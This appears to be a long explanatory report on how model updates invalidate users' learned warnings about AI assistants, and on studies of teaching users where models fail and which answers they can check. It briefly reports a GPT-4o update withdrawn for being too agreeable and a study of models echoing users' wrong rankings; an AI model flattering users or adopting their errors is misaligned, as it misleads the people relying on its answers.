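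Some apparent flips are due to chance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, two runs of the unchanged model will produce a right answer followed by a wrong one 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Sheng and Lu avoided this problem by always taking the most probable next word. A hospital usually can't do that with a commercial assistant, so it should ask each question more than once both before and after the update.

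Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting which answers will flip, and none was best for every task or every update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often on harder mathematics and code. They also showed that a program could use such signals to send risky questions back to the old model. These methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which closed commercial models don't provide.

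Developers can reduce new errors during training. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × dissonance

Dissonance is the new model's loss on the examples that the old model got right, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty in training. Without the penalty, the researchers first retrained a simple classifier that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. The new version was more accurate overall, but it was wrong on 60 percent of the cases that the old version had got right. With the penalty, developers could raise compatibility somewhat while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably.

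For language models, *MUSCLE* trains an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to preserve the old model's right answers. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut the negative flip rate by about 40 percent, and across the updates tested it mostly kept the gains in accuracy. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes earlier methods, such as having the old model choose among the new one's candidate answers or mixing the two models' predictions. These methods keep the old model running, so every answer takes more computation. Compatibility also doesn't help new users, who never learned what the old model did well and would be better served by the most accurate model available.

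### Changes that users cannot see in the name

Staff can't tell that guidance is out of date unless they know the model has changed, and the name on the screen often doesn't show that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record many such changes. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two settings. By mistake, it also did so at the Extended setting, which is meant for questions that need more thorough reasoning. It restored that setting on 4 February and described the episode in an entry of the same date. For 25 days, anyone who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label. The comparison of effort settings showed that a cut in reasoning can turn mathematics from a model's best category into its worst.

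Developers also change a model's instructions or the model itself without renaming it. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to make its tone more conversational. It updated the model again in February. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had improved GPT-4o's problem-solving in science and mathematics. Four days later, it withdrew its latest update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. A test that contains only clearly worded questions with one right answer could miss that kind of fault, so a maintainer should include some questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer.

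One name can also cover several models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 "GPT-6" in ordinary chats has meant GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on the free plan and the paid Go plan, while the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. Kelly and colleagues scored GPT-6 Astra at 83.4 percent and GPT-6 Luna at 25.6 percent on the measure that requires 16 right answers out of 16. If a hospital tests its Enterprise account and publishes a warning about "GPT-6", a nurse who uses a free account at home will apply it to a much weaker model.

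The model can change during a working day too. From March 2026, OpenAI switched paying users who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance to GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't appear in their list of models. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models that month, existing conversations continued on successor models, so a user who reopened an old chat got answers from a different model. Retirement also affects researchers. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select their prompts but could not include it in their results because Google had begun redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

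Changing an assistant's tools can also change where it fails. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from two of its models and moved those functions into the chat. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools or a system prompt, so their scores wouldn't reflect a change to either one.

OpenAI admitted in August 2024 that it did not yet have a good way to tell users in detail how an update changes a model's behaviour. Its help page *What to expect when models change* now prepares users for changes in tone and style, but does not tell them which tasks the new model performs better or worse on.

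### How much changed in 69 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the day Axios published *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later, on 9 November. The table compares these two models, and two other pairs, on the all-16 measure at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics and rule-following | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
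|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.7% | 69.6% | 48.5% | 34.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 76.8% | 69.6% | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |

Fable's scores more than doubled on spatial tasks and vision but hardly changed on reasoning and language. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists reasoning among the improvements, perhaps because the model got better at harder problems than these. Users who had learned that Fable 5.1 was unreliable with images had to revise that belief about ten weeks later, but what they knew about its reasoning stayed roughly true.

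The all-16 measure makes the change look larger than it is for someone who asks each question once. On single tries, Fable's failure rate fell by about half, from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. Fable 5.2 also refused fewer requests, but this explains little of the gain. If refusals, cut-off answers and technical faults counted as right, the overall score would have risen by 22 points rather than 24.

An upgrade can raise scores at one effort setting and lower them at another. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but at low effort the score fell from 80.9 percent to 74.3 percent. The newer model reasoned less at low effort, using an average of 14 tokens per answer instead of 65. Each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the fall could be due to chance, but a hospital whose staff use the model at low effort has good reason to test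 the new version before switching.

### What a stale warning costs

A warning that was worth following can do harm once the model improves. In the earlier example of a region with 90 questions, the first model got 40 wrong and the better model got eight wrong. Suppose a right answer does one unit of good and a wrong answer does two units of harm. Avoiding the region left a user 2 × 40 − 50 = 30 units better off with the first model, but leaves them 82 − 2 × 8 = 66 units worse off with the better one. If the warning had told users to check the answers instead, those who followed the outdated version would have lost only the time spent checking.

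Users who avoid a task are unlikely to discover that the model can now do it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 answers from an AI. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases, the estimate didn't change. This may not be stubbornness, because one result often justifies only a small change and people may round their estimates. But participants saw whether the AI was right even when they had chosen not to use it, whereas a nurse who avoids asking the model for dose conversions doesn't see whether it would get them right.

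Participants were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. A maintainer who withdraws a warning could therefore show staff a few questions that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The maintainer could also include the new error rate so that staff don't judge from the examples alone.

### What the maintainer can do

The easiest measure is to put a date and a version on every statement. A warning might read, "In tests on 20 November, Model X on the hospital account, set to high effort, got about one in three dose conversions wrong. This warning is valid until 20 January or the next model change." The warning should name the account as well as the model because different plans can use different models under the same name.

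The maintainer should retest whenever the developer announces a change, and also on a schedule, perhaps monthly, because the developer may announce some changes late. Retesting an old warning takes little work. Suppose one in three answers in the region used to be wrong, and the maintainer asks the new model 40 questions from it. If the error rate hadn't changed, the chance of five or fewer wrong answers would be about 1 in 400, so that result would be good evidence that the model has improved.

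Finding new errors in trusted tasks takes more work. A model that gets 40 out of 40 questions right could still have an error rate of around 7 percent, about the rate at which the new readmission classifier failed on elderly patients. So the hospital should spend most of its testing on the tasks staff rely on most and check least. It should keep the old questions, answers and grades private, so it can calculate a compatibility score for its own work.

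When a warning expires before anyone has retested the model, the maintainer must decide whether to leave the warning up. For a task as dangerous as dose conversion, a sensible compromise is to replace "don't use it for this" with "check every answer" until new results arrive. Where errors do little harm, the maintainer can withdraw the warning.

An organisation can also delay the change. OpenAI moves large workplaces and universities to its newest models automatically, but its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets them keep some older ones for a limited time. When OpenAI announced the retirement of two models in May 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other. That is enough time for a round of tests, but staff who stay on the old model will still encounter its errors. On the tasks above, for example, Fable 5.1 failed about twice as often as Fable 5.2.

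The last option is to teach only the failure patterns that have survived several releases. Vision was the weakest of the four categories for 16 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested at high effort, including both versions of Fable. A lesson about images would therefore have remained valid after the change from 5.1 to 5.2, though its estimate of the risk would have needed correcting. But lasting patterns tend to be broad, and users have no warning while the patterns are being confirmed. Fable's last three releases came in June, September and November, so confirming a pattern across all three would have taken about five months. Even a long-lived pattern can end with the next release, and vision was not the weakest category for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test. It makes sense to use training time for the few patterns that last, and to keep narrower warnings, such as the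 one about dose conversions, on a dated page that staff can consult.

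## Teach the rules and test whether users learned them

Training takes more of people's time than a page of warnings, so an organisation needs to know whether it works. Mozannar and colleagues tried it on two tasks and found a gain on only one. Stringham and colleagues then repeated the test that had shown no gain, using a different measure, and got a strongly positive result, though neither result is as clear as it first looks.

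### How the IntegrAI lessons work

The 2021 course by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag left learners to work out each rule, whereas the IntegrAI course states it for them.

Learners first practise a few cases without the AI, then read a card with basic facts about it. For spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, the card listed an accuracy of 78 percent for the AI and 72 percent for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy as 90 percent on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62 percent on those with one to four, and 86 percent on those with none. Learners couldn't apply these three figures directly, because they would first have to know whether the photograph contained a traffic light. At best they could infer that the AI missed lights more often than it reported lights that weren't there.

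A lesson follows for each region:

1. The learner decides one case from the region, with the AI's answer on the screen and a button for adopting it.
2. The program reveals whether the learner and the AI were right.
3. The program explains that the case belongs to a larger region. It shows a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of the AI and of people, and a gallery of similar cases.

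After the last lesson, the program repeats every lesson whose case the learner got wrong, much as the language-learning app Duolingo does. After a marketing question in one lesson of the second study, learners read that they should rely on the AI for questions about pricing, branding and advertising, because it got 92 percent of them right and people got 40 percent.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested showing users the rules as they worked. A program checked whether each new case fell inside a known region and, if so, displayed the rule next to the AI's answer. Users then didn't have to remember the rules or decide which one applied.

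### Traffic lights: a gain, but with vague rules

The researchers recruited 50 people per group through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They measured team accuracy, which is how often a person assisted by the model gives the right final answer. Each person judged 20 photographs per condition in the first study and answered 15 exam questions per condition in the second.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
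|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, no lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after examples and feedback only | 80.4% | not tested |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised team accuracy from 77.2 to 82.6 percent (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who took the lessons adopted the AI's answer in 25.5 percent of cases, compared with 16.5 percent for those who didn't, and decided about two seconds faster.

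It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. The group in the last row practised on examples from regions found by another method, and received feedback but no rules. It did not score significantly higher than the group without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain from the full lessons came from more than familiarity with the task. But the group with full lessons scored only 2.2 points higher than the group without rules. Each score has a standard error of more than one point, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

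The wording of the rules is another reason for doubt. One region was described as scenes of "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Several other descriptions mentioned traffic lights, so a learner would have had to know the answer already to apply them. Practice, feedback and the galleries of examples probably helped these learners more than the written rules did.

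### Exam questions: clear rules, but no gain

The second study used GPT-3.5-turbo and 14 subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The researchers chose five subjects where the model did much better than its average, five where it did much worse, and four in between. Participants saw the model's answer with a one-sentence explanation, and the lessons covered seven regions. The rules were far clearer, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience".

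The lessons did not improve team accuracy, which was 75.0 percent without them and 74.4 percent with them, and participants adopted the model's answer equally often in both cases. People who saw the advice on the screen but had no lessons scored 69.8 percent and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.101), but the result does not support the idea that software can replace teaching by choosing the right rule for the user.

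Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the wide gap in ability between the model and the participants left little for the lessons to improve. They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often contained signs of uncertainty, such as statements that a question lacked information, which warned even people who had no training. Finally, every participant, including those in the group without lessons, had read the card, which for this task listed accuracy by subject, such as 86 percent for psychology and sociology, 44 percent for moral scenarios and 43 percent for machine learning. The group without lessons had therefore already learned much of what the lessons contained.

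The card's figures show that the warnings could have helped only a little. The model averaged about 50 percent in its five weakest subjects, while people working alone averaged 53 percent across all subjects. If people also averaged 53 percent in those five, someone who always ignored the model there would gain about three points in those subjects and one point overall. The study could not have detected such a gain, because each group's score had a standard error of 1.7 points. Advice to trust the model in its strong subjects could have raised scores further, but people without lessons were already slightly more accurate than the model alone.

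### Asking people to predict failures

Stringham and colleagues measured error anticipation, which is how well a user predicts, before seeing the model's answer, whether it will be correct. The user doesn't need to know the correct answer. The researchers argued that team accuracy was the wrong measure for this task.

Their 20 participants each read 20 multiple-choice questions, chose "would use AI", "would not use AI" or "uncertain" for each, and gave a reason. They then took lessons based on the rules from the 2023 study and judged the same 20 questions again in a new order. Five of the questions matched none of the rules, to test whether people would apply the rules too widely.

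After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants scored higher (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained more (20 percentage points) than those with it (11 points). One person still scored only 25 percent afterward.

The results varied widely by subject. The table shows the share of responses that the study counted as correct.

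| Type of question | Before lessons | After lessons | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | −52 |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | −42 |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% | −19 |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% | none |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | +32 |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% | +34 |
| No matching rule | 0% | 63% | +63 |
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | +74 |

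### Matching a question to a rule

Stringham and colleagues think the declines happened because participants applied rules to questions that those rules didn't cover. One rule was to rely on the model for sociology questions. Moral scenarios, which ask whether a person's behaviour is wrong, can look like sociology. Participants expected the model to fail on these questions 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. In machine learning and statistics, participants seem to have applied a warning about mathematical calculations. Computer science questions didn't resemble anything in the rules, and the score on them didn't change.

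Nearly all the subjects that improved were named in the rules, and none of those that declined were. Users therefore need to know where a rule stops applying as well as what it covers. The rule "Rely on it for sociology, but not for judging whether an action was wrong" would have prevented the worst mistake in this study. The IntegrAI gallery shows only cases from inside the region, so learners never see the cases just outside it that would teach them its limits. The 2021 course included contrasting cases from the edge of each region, which would be worth restoring.

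The same problem would affect the hospital's warning about dose conversions. A nurse who asks "how many ml for 250 micrograms?" may not think of it as a conversion, while a colleague may stop asking the assistant about drugs entirely. The hospital can test for this without running the model, by showing staff 20 real requests, including near misses, and asking which rule, if any, applies to each. If experienced staff disagree, the hospital needs to rewrite the rule before teaching it.

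### How far to trust the positive result

The researchers first tried to recruit strangers through Prolific. In a pilot with six people, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited from their own network, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. These participants could ask questions about the task and may have wanted the study to succeed. The failed pilots also suggest that the method may not work as well with ordinary users.

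No group judged the questions twice without lessons. Some participants would probably have scored higher the second time anyway, because they understood the task better or had thought about the questions longer. Both rounds also used the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether the lessons help with new ones.

The scoring may matter even more, because the study marked responses against what the lessons taught. When no rule matched, the correct response was "uncertain". Nobody chose it before the lessons, but participants could hardly have known that they should. The rise from 0 to 63 percent on these questions adds about three correct responses out of 20 per person, or 16 points on the overall score. The average gain was between 11 and 20 points, so most of it could come from learning when to press "uncertain", which is useful but different from learning where the model fails.

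Even the decline in machine learning is ambiguous. The study counted it as a mistake when participants became less willing to use the model for that subject. But the card from the 2023 study put GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in machine learning at 43 percent, so avoiding it there would be sensible. Scoring each prediction against the model's results over several attempts would remove this ambiguity.

The large gains on global facts and elementary mathematics suggest that people can learn a clear rule and recognise the questions it covers. The study gives much weaker evidence that the lessons improved their judgement overall.

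### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose a model gets 8 of the 20 questions in a region right, and a user working alone would also get 8 right. Before the lesson, the user accepts all the model's answers. Afterwards, the user expects the model to fail and ignores all its answers. The user now anticipates errors much better but still ends up with 8 right answers. If the user could instead ask a colleague who gets 18 right, the same lesson would add 10 right answers.

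Participants in the exam study had no such colleague. They could learn that GPT-3.5-turbo is bad at machine learning without knowing any themselves, and the model's answer might still be their best option. Stringham and colleagues say that helping users who know they shouldn't use a model but can't do the task themselves is an open problem. Outside a study, such users can often look something up, ask an expert or postpone the decision, so a fair test of team accuracy should allow those options too.

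Team accuracy can also rise without anyone learning where the AI fails. For example, practice on blurred photographs may just make people better at seeing traffic lights. Scores for error anticipation become less informative as models improve. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, a user can score 95 percent by always predicting success, without learning anything. Researchers should therefore report the percentage of failures that users predicted and, separately, the percentage of successes they predicted.

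People who know where a model fails may still rely on it there, so even accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance without requiring users to know the answer. They had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on new ones. Each successful diagram paid 50 cents. The program drew a random price for each attempt, and participants bought the attempt at that price only if they had bid at least as much. Their best strategy was to bid 50 cents multiplied by their estimated chance of success, so a bid of 25 cents would mean the participant expected to succeed half the time.

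People who had seen one error in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five in ten bid 21 cents. The difference in error rates alone would justify a drop of 20 cents rather than 6, but participants wrote their own prompts, so their bids also reflect confidence in their own skill. A teaching study could use the same method to compare bids inside and outside a taught region. If the lessons worked, bids would fall inside the region and stay roughly the same outside it.

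### What studies of chatbot training have found

Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what happens in a chat, where users choose what to ask, follow up on unclear answers and use only parts of a reply. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false answers from chatbots, separates three things that studies often mix up: whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Nearly all the reviewed studies measured the effect on decisions, and few measured doubt. General warnings had the weakest effects. Descriptions of where a system fails looked more promising, but no study compared a risky subject with a safer one, so the evidence can't show that people become more careful where they need to.

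General lessons can lead people to reject more right answers without clearly helping them reject wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high school students eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits. They accepted 49 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also rejected 37 percent of the right solutions, compared with 19 percent, which a study that measured only overreliance would have missed. Over eight puzzles, students who read the text accepted an average of about 0.3 fewer wrong solutions and rejected about 0.7 more right ones than the other group.

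Understanding a system better doesn't always help people catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The second group understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, but such a small trial can settle little. The larger study's result means that a quiz about the lessons can't replace watching people work.

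Two studies from 2026 used settings closer to ordinary chat. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French middle-school students a two-hour workshop on how language models fail and how to question their answers. Two days later, the students solved six new science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of them left out important information. When students used an incomplete prompt, those who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those who hadn't.

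The researchers scored each final answer as wrong, partly right or right. Workshop students averaged 11.4 out of 20 and the others 10.3. Unlike the Stringham study, this one had an untaught group, a delay and new tasks. But the school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Also, 27 workshop students missed the test, and the workshop taught general habits rather than particular failure regions.

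Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about one failure, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. The score compared the top six items with an expert ranking, allowing partial credit and giving more weight to the highest places. Between the second and third tasks, one group learned ways to avoid prompting the model to agree, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question, while the other learned general prompting advice.

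Final rankings did not improve significantly more in the first group, but the odds that the model repeated a user's wrong item at the same rank were about three-quarters lower than in the other group. The model still carried over other mistakes from users' first rankings. A lesson can therefore change the model's answers in a chat as well as the user's judgement of them. Researchers should grade the two separately, since better advice from the model may not lead to a better decision.

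### A better study for open-ended chat

A stronger study would combine parts of these designs with rules that have already survived testing on new questions. The hospital, for example, could randomly assign its staff to three groups. The first would take lessons on dose conversions and one or two other failure regions. The second would spend the same time practising on the same examples, with feedback but no rules. The third would receive only the usual notice that the assistant can make mistakes. Neither of the last two groups should see a card listing the model's weak subjects. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the rules add to practice.

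Before the lessons, each participant would list tasks they expect to use the assistant for in the coming weeks. If they made the lists afterward, people who had learned to avoid difficult tasks would choose easier ones, and their results would look better for that reason alone. The researchers should still record which tasks participants later decide to do without the assistant, since the lessons may be meant to teach people not to use it where it fails.

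Participants' own tasks won't produce enough failures. If one request in 20 falls inside a taught region, 100 people making ten requests each will make about 50 such requests. If the model gets a third of those wrong, the group will encounter only about 17 failures. The study therefore also needs assigned tasks, some inside the regions, some just outside and some unrelated. Participants should be free to write their own prompts and ask follow-up questions on both their own tasks and the assigned ones.

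Before sending each request, participants would say which rule applies, if any, and predict how good the answer will be. Their choice of rule would show whether they matched the task to the right one, and their prediction would show whether they expected a failure. Records of what they then checked or changed would show whether they acted on that expectation.

To allow for answers that are partly right, an expert can list what a good answer must contain before seeing the model's reply, and give more weight to the most important points. An omitted allergy should cost a patient summary far more than an omitted appointment. The expert's grade *g* and the participant's prediction *p* both run from 0 to 1, so the prediction error is (*p* − *g*)². A useful overall score is

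1 − (average error of the participant's predictions) / (average error from always predicting the mean grade)

The score is 0 for always predicting the mean grade and 1 for predicting every grade perfectly. Suppose four summaries receive grades of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Always predicting the mean, 0.75, gives an average squared error of 0.0675. A nurse who predicts 0.8 for the first three and 0.4 for the last has an average squared error of 0.01 and scores about 0.85. Unlike a simple count of right predictions, this score gives no credit for knowing only that the model is usually good.

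The researchers would also grade the participant's finished work, done with access to the colleagues and reference books that staff normally have, because a good answer from the model doesn't guarantee good work. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) classified 315 attempts at quiz problems with ChatGPT. In 66 of them, which it called "failed applications", students followed the chatbot's help without getting the intended result. In 65, they relied on it appropriately.

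The test should come at least two weeks after the lessons, because even Clerc and colleagues waited only two days. A second test after the next model update would show whether staff stop following a rule when the maintainer withdraws it, or keep avoiding tasks the new model can do.

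## Teach users which answers they can check

The lessons so far cover where a model fails. Users can also decide what to do with an answer based on how easily they could check it. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant which of a patient's twelve medicines carries a warning about grapefruit juice. If the assistant names one, she can check that medicine's leaflet in a minute or two, however often the assistant gets such questions wrong. If the answer is "none", she has to read all twelve leaflets to be sure.

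Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given user can check a given answer. The nurse's two possible answers differ in verifiability, even though they come from the same model and respond to the same question. There is a case for teaching users to judge verifiability first, and to learn the model's weak spots only where answers are hard to check.

### The argument from verifiability

The case comes from research on why AI explanations so rarely help. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, looked at systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. Researchers had expected people to use advice better if the system explained it, but in most experiments the explanations made no difference or led people to accept more wrong advice. Fok and Weld's argument has five steps:

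1. The person accepts or rejects one piece of advice at a time, and the system's average accuracy doesn't show whether this piece is right.
2. Someone who goes by average accuracy alone will always follow whichever of the two is usually better, so the pair can do no better than that one.
3. Someone who can tell right advice from wrong can keep the right advice and work out the rest alone, so the pair can do better than either.
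4. This saves effort only if checking the advice takes much less work than solving the problem.
5. The person must also know enough about the task to recognise a right answer.

An explanation therefore helps only as far as it makes the advice easier to check, whether or not it describes how the system reached its answer. One of their examples is a system that answers whether there is a way through a maze. If it also draws the path, the user can confirm that there is a way through by tracing it. Otherwise, the user has to solve the maze. As with the leaflets, the check works in only one direction, because a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

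The third step holds even for a very inaccurate AI. Suppose an AI categorizes 10 percent of images correctly and a person working alone categorizes 80 percent correctly. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, together they will be right 82 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. In 24 of them, the AI's explanation didn't let the person check its answer. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone, and in the other three they did just as well without the explanation. In the five comparisons where the explanation did allow a check, the two together did better than either alone. But Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed a check, after the results were public, and most of the experiments used narrow classifiers.

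Fok and Weld also accept that people can beat average accuracy by recognising the kind of case in front of them. Photographers do this when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, which is a failure region for the camera. Whether users should learn about failure regions or about checks therefore depends on how much time and effort each takes.

### What a check costs and what it saves

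*Generate but verify*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes Bob Carpenter's argument that checking a chatbot's answer can be much easier than producing it. Carpenter, who uses chatbots to write code, never remembers the exact commands for drawing a plot, but he can verify the code once he has it. He was replying to the economist Gary Smith, who had argued that people can't trust a language model's answer unless they already know it, in which case they don't need to ask.

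A simple model shows when each of them is right. Suppose a task takes *w* minutes to do alone, checking the model's answer takes *c* minutes, and the model errs with probability *p*. A user who asks and checks always spends *c* minutes, and spends another *w* minutes whenever the answer is wrong. The average is *c* + *pw*, which is less than *w* when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*w*

If a task takes 60 minutes and checking the model's answer takes 5, asking the model saves time on average as long as it errs less than 92 percent of the time. If the check takes 50 minutes, asking saves time only below an error rate of 17 percent. These figures assume that asking takes no time, a wrong answer is useless, and the check never fails. Users therefore need a fairly good estimate of the model's accuracy when checking is slow, but hardly need one when it is quick.

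Two readers who commented on the blog post described opposite ends of this range. One needs half an hour to type a complex database query. Claude's version is usually wrong, but so clearly written that the errors are quick to find. The other reader finds it harder to verify plausible prose than to write it.

Measurements of fact-checking support the second reader. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people check individual sentences from Gemini's replies by researching them online. Participants took about 2.4 minutes per sentence, so a reply with 20 factual sentences would take about 48 minutes to check. They judged only 75.1 percent of sentences correctly.

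Since checks fail, the model needs two more terms. Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that pass the check, and *L* the loss from each one, expressed in minutes of work. The average cost of asking and checking becomes

*c* + *p*(1 − *m*)*w* + *pmL*

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, checking the model's answer takes 5 minutes, 10 percent of answers are wrong and the check misses 30 percent of errors, the expected time with the model is 9.2 minutes plus 0.03*L*, where *L* is the loss from a missed error in minutes of work. Asking the model is still worthwhile unless a missed error does more damage than losing about 28 hours of work. If the check takes 50 minutes, that limit drops to about three hours. A wrong colour in a draft plot does far less damage than either limit, but a wrong dose can do far more.

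These limits assume that the person makes no mistakes when working alone. If the nurse would get 5 percent of such tasks wrong by herself, then 100 tasks done alone contain five errors. With the assistant and the check, three errors get through, and she adds about 0.35 when she redoes the seven answers that failed the check. The total is about 3.35, so asking the assistant is safer however large the loss from an error is. High stakes are therefore not enough reason to avoid a model, because the choice depends on which way of working lets fewer errors through.

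People accept less wrong advice from an AI when the advice is easier to check, at least in mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that when the task was hard, people used the explanations and accepted less wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. People accepted more wrong advice when the explanations were harder to understand, and less when a right answer earned a bonus. The paper concluded that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, which suggests that making answers easier to check may do more than urging people to be careful.

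### Five common uses compared

mySociety's *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* sorts tasks by how expensive they are to do and how expensive the result is to check. AI helps most where the work is expensive and the check is cheap. Where the work is cheap and the check is expensive, mySociety, a civic technology organisation, advises having a person do it. The table below applies the same idea to five uses and adds the cost of an error. The times are rough estimates.

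| Use | Check available to the user | What the check can miss | Harm from a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof written for a proof checker | A program tests every step, often within minutes | A formal statement that doesn't mean what the user intended | Usually low, higher if software safety depends on it |
| Code with tests | Run the tests, seconds to minutes | Cases that the tests don't cover | Low for a draft chart, high for published results |
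| Summary of a text at hand | Compare each statement with the text, minutes | Anything important that the summary leaves out | Low for a news article, high for a patient's history |
| Legal citation | Look up the case, a minute or two, then read it, up to an hour | With the look-up alone, a real case that doesn't support the point | High |
| Medical advice | Compare a dose with an official leaflet, minutes. A diagnosis may need an examination | Facts about the patient that the leaflet doesn't cover | High |

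Proofs are the clearest example of answers that can be checked easily and with near certainty. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls this approach "LLM proposes, verifier disposes" and argues for extending it to law by writing legal claims in a formal language that a program can check. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal version matches what the law means, which lawyers often disagree about.

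In the row on legal citations, users can easily confuse checking that a case exists with checking that it is described accurately. Looking up the case does only the first. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that a false description of a real case can still pass routine review because it sounds right. Software doesn't yet catch these errors reliably. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from court briefs and tested automatic checkers on them. The best scored 68.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many errors a checker finds with how many of its alarms are right. Misrepresented content was the hardest kind of error for every system. Guidance should therefore name the check as well as the task, because "check your citations" can mean just looking up the case.

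mySociety puts summaries among the results that are cheap to check. That is true of the statements in a summary but not of its omissions, which a reader can find only by going back to the full text.

### What people check in practice

Most people say they check AI answers. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes and 24 percent said they rarely or never did. A quarter compared answers with other sources, and 11 percent checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the tool, or checking defeated the purpose of using it.

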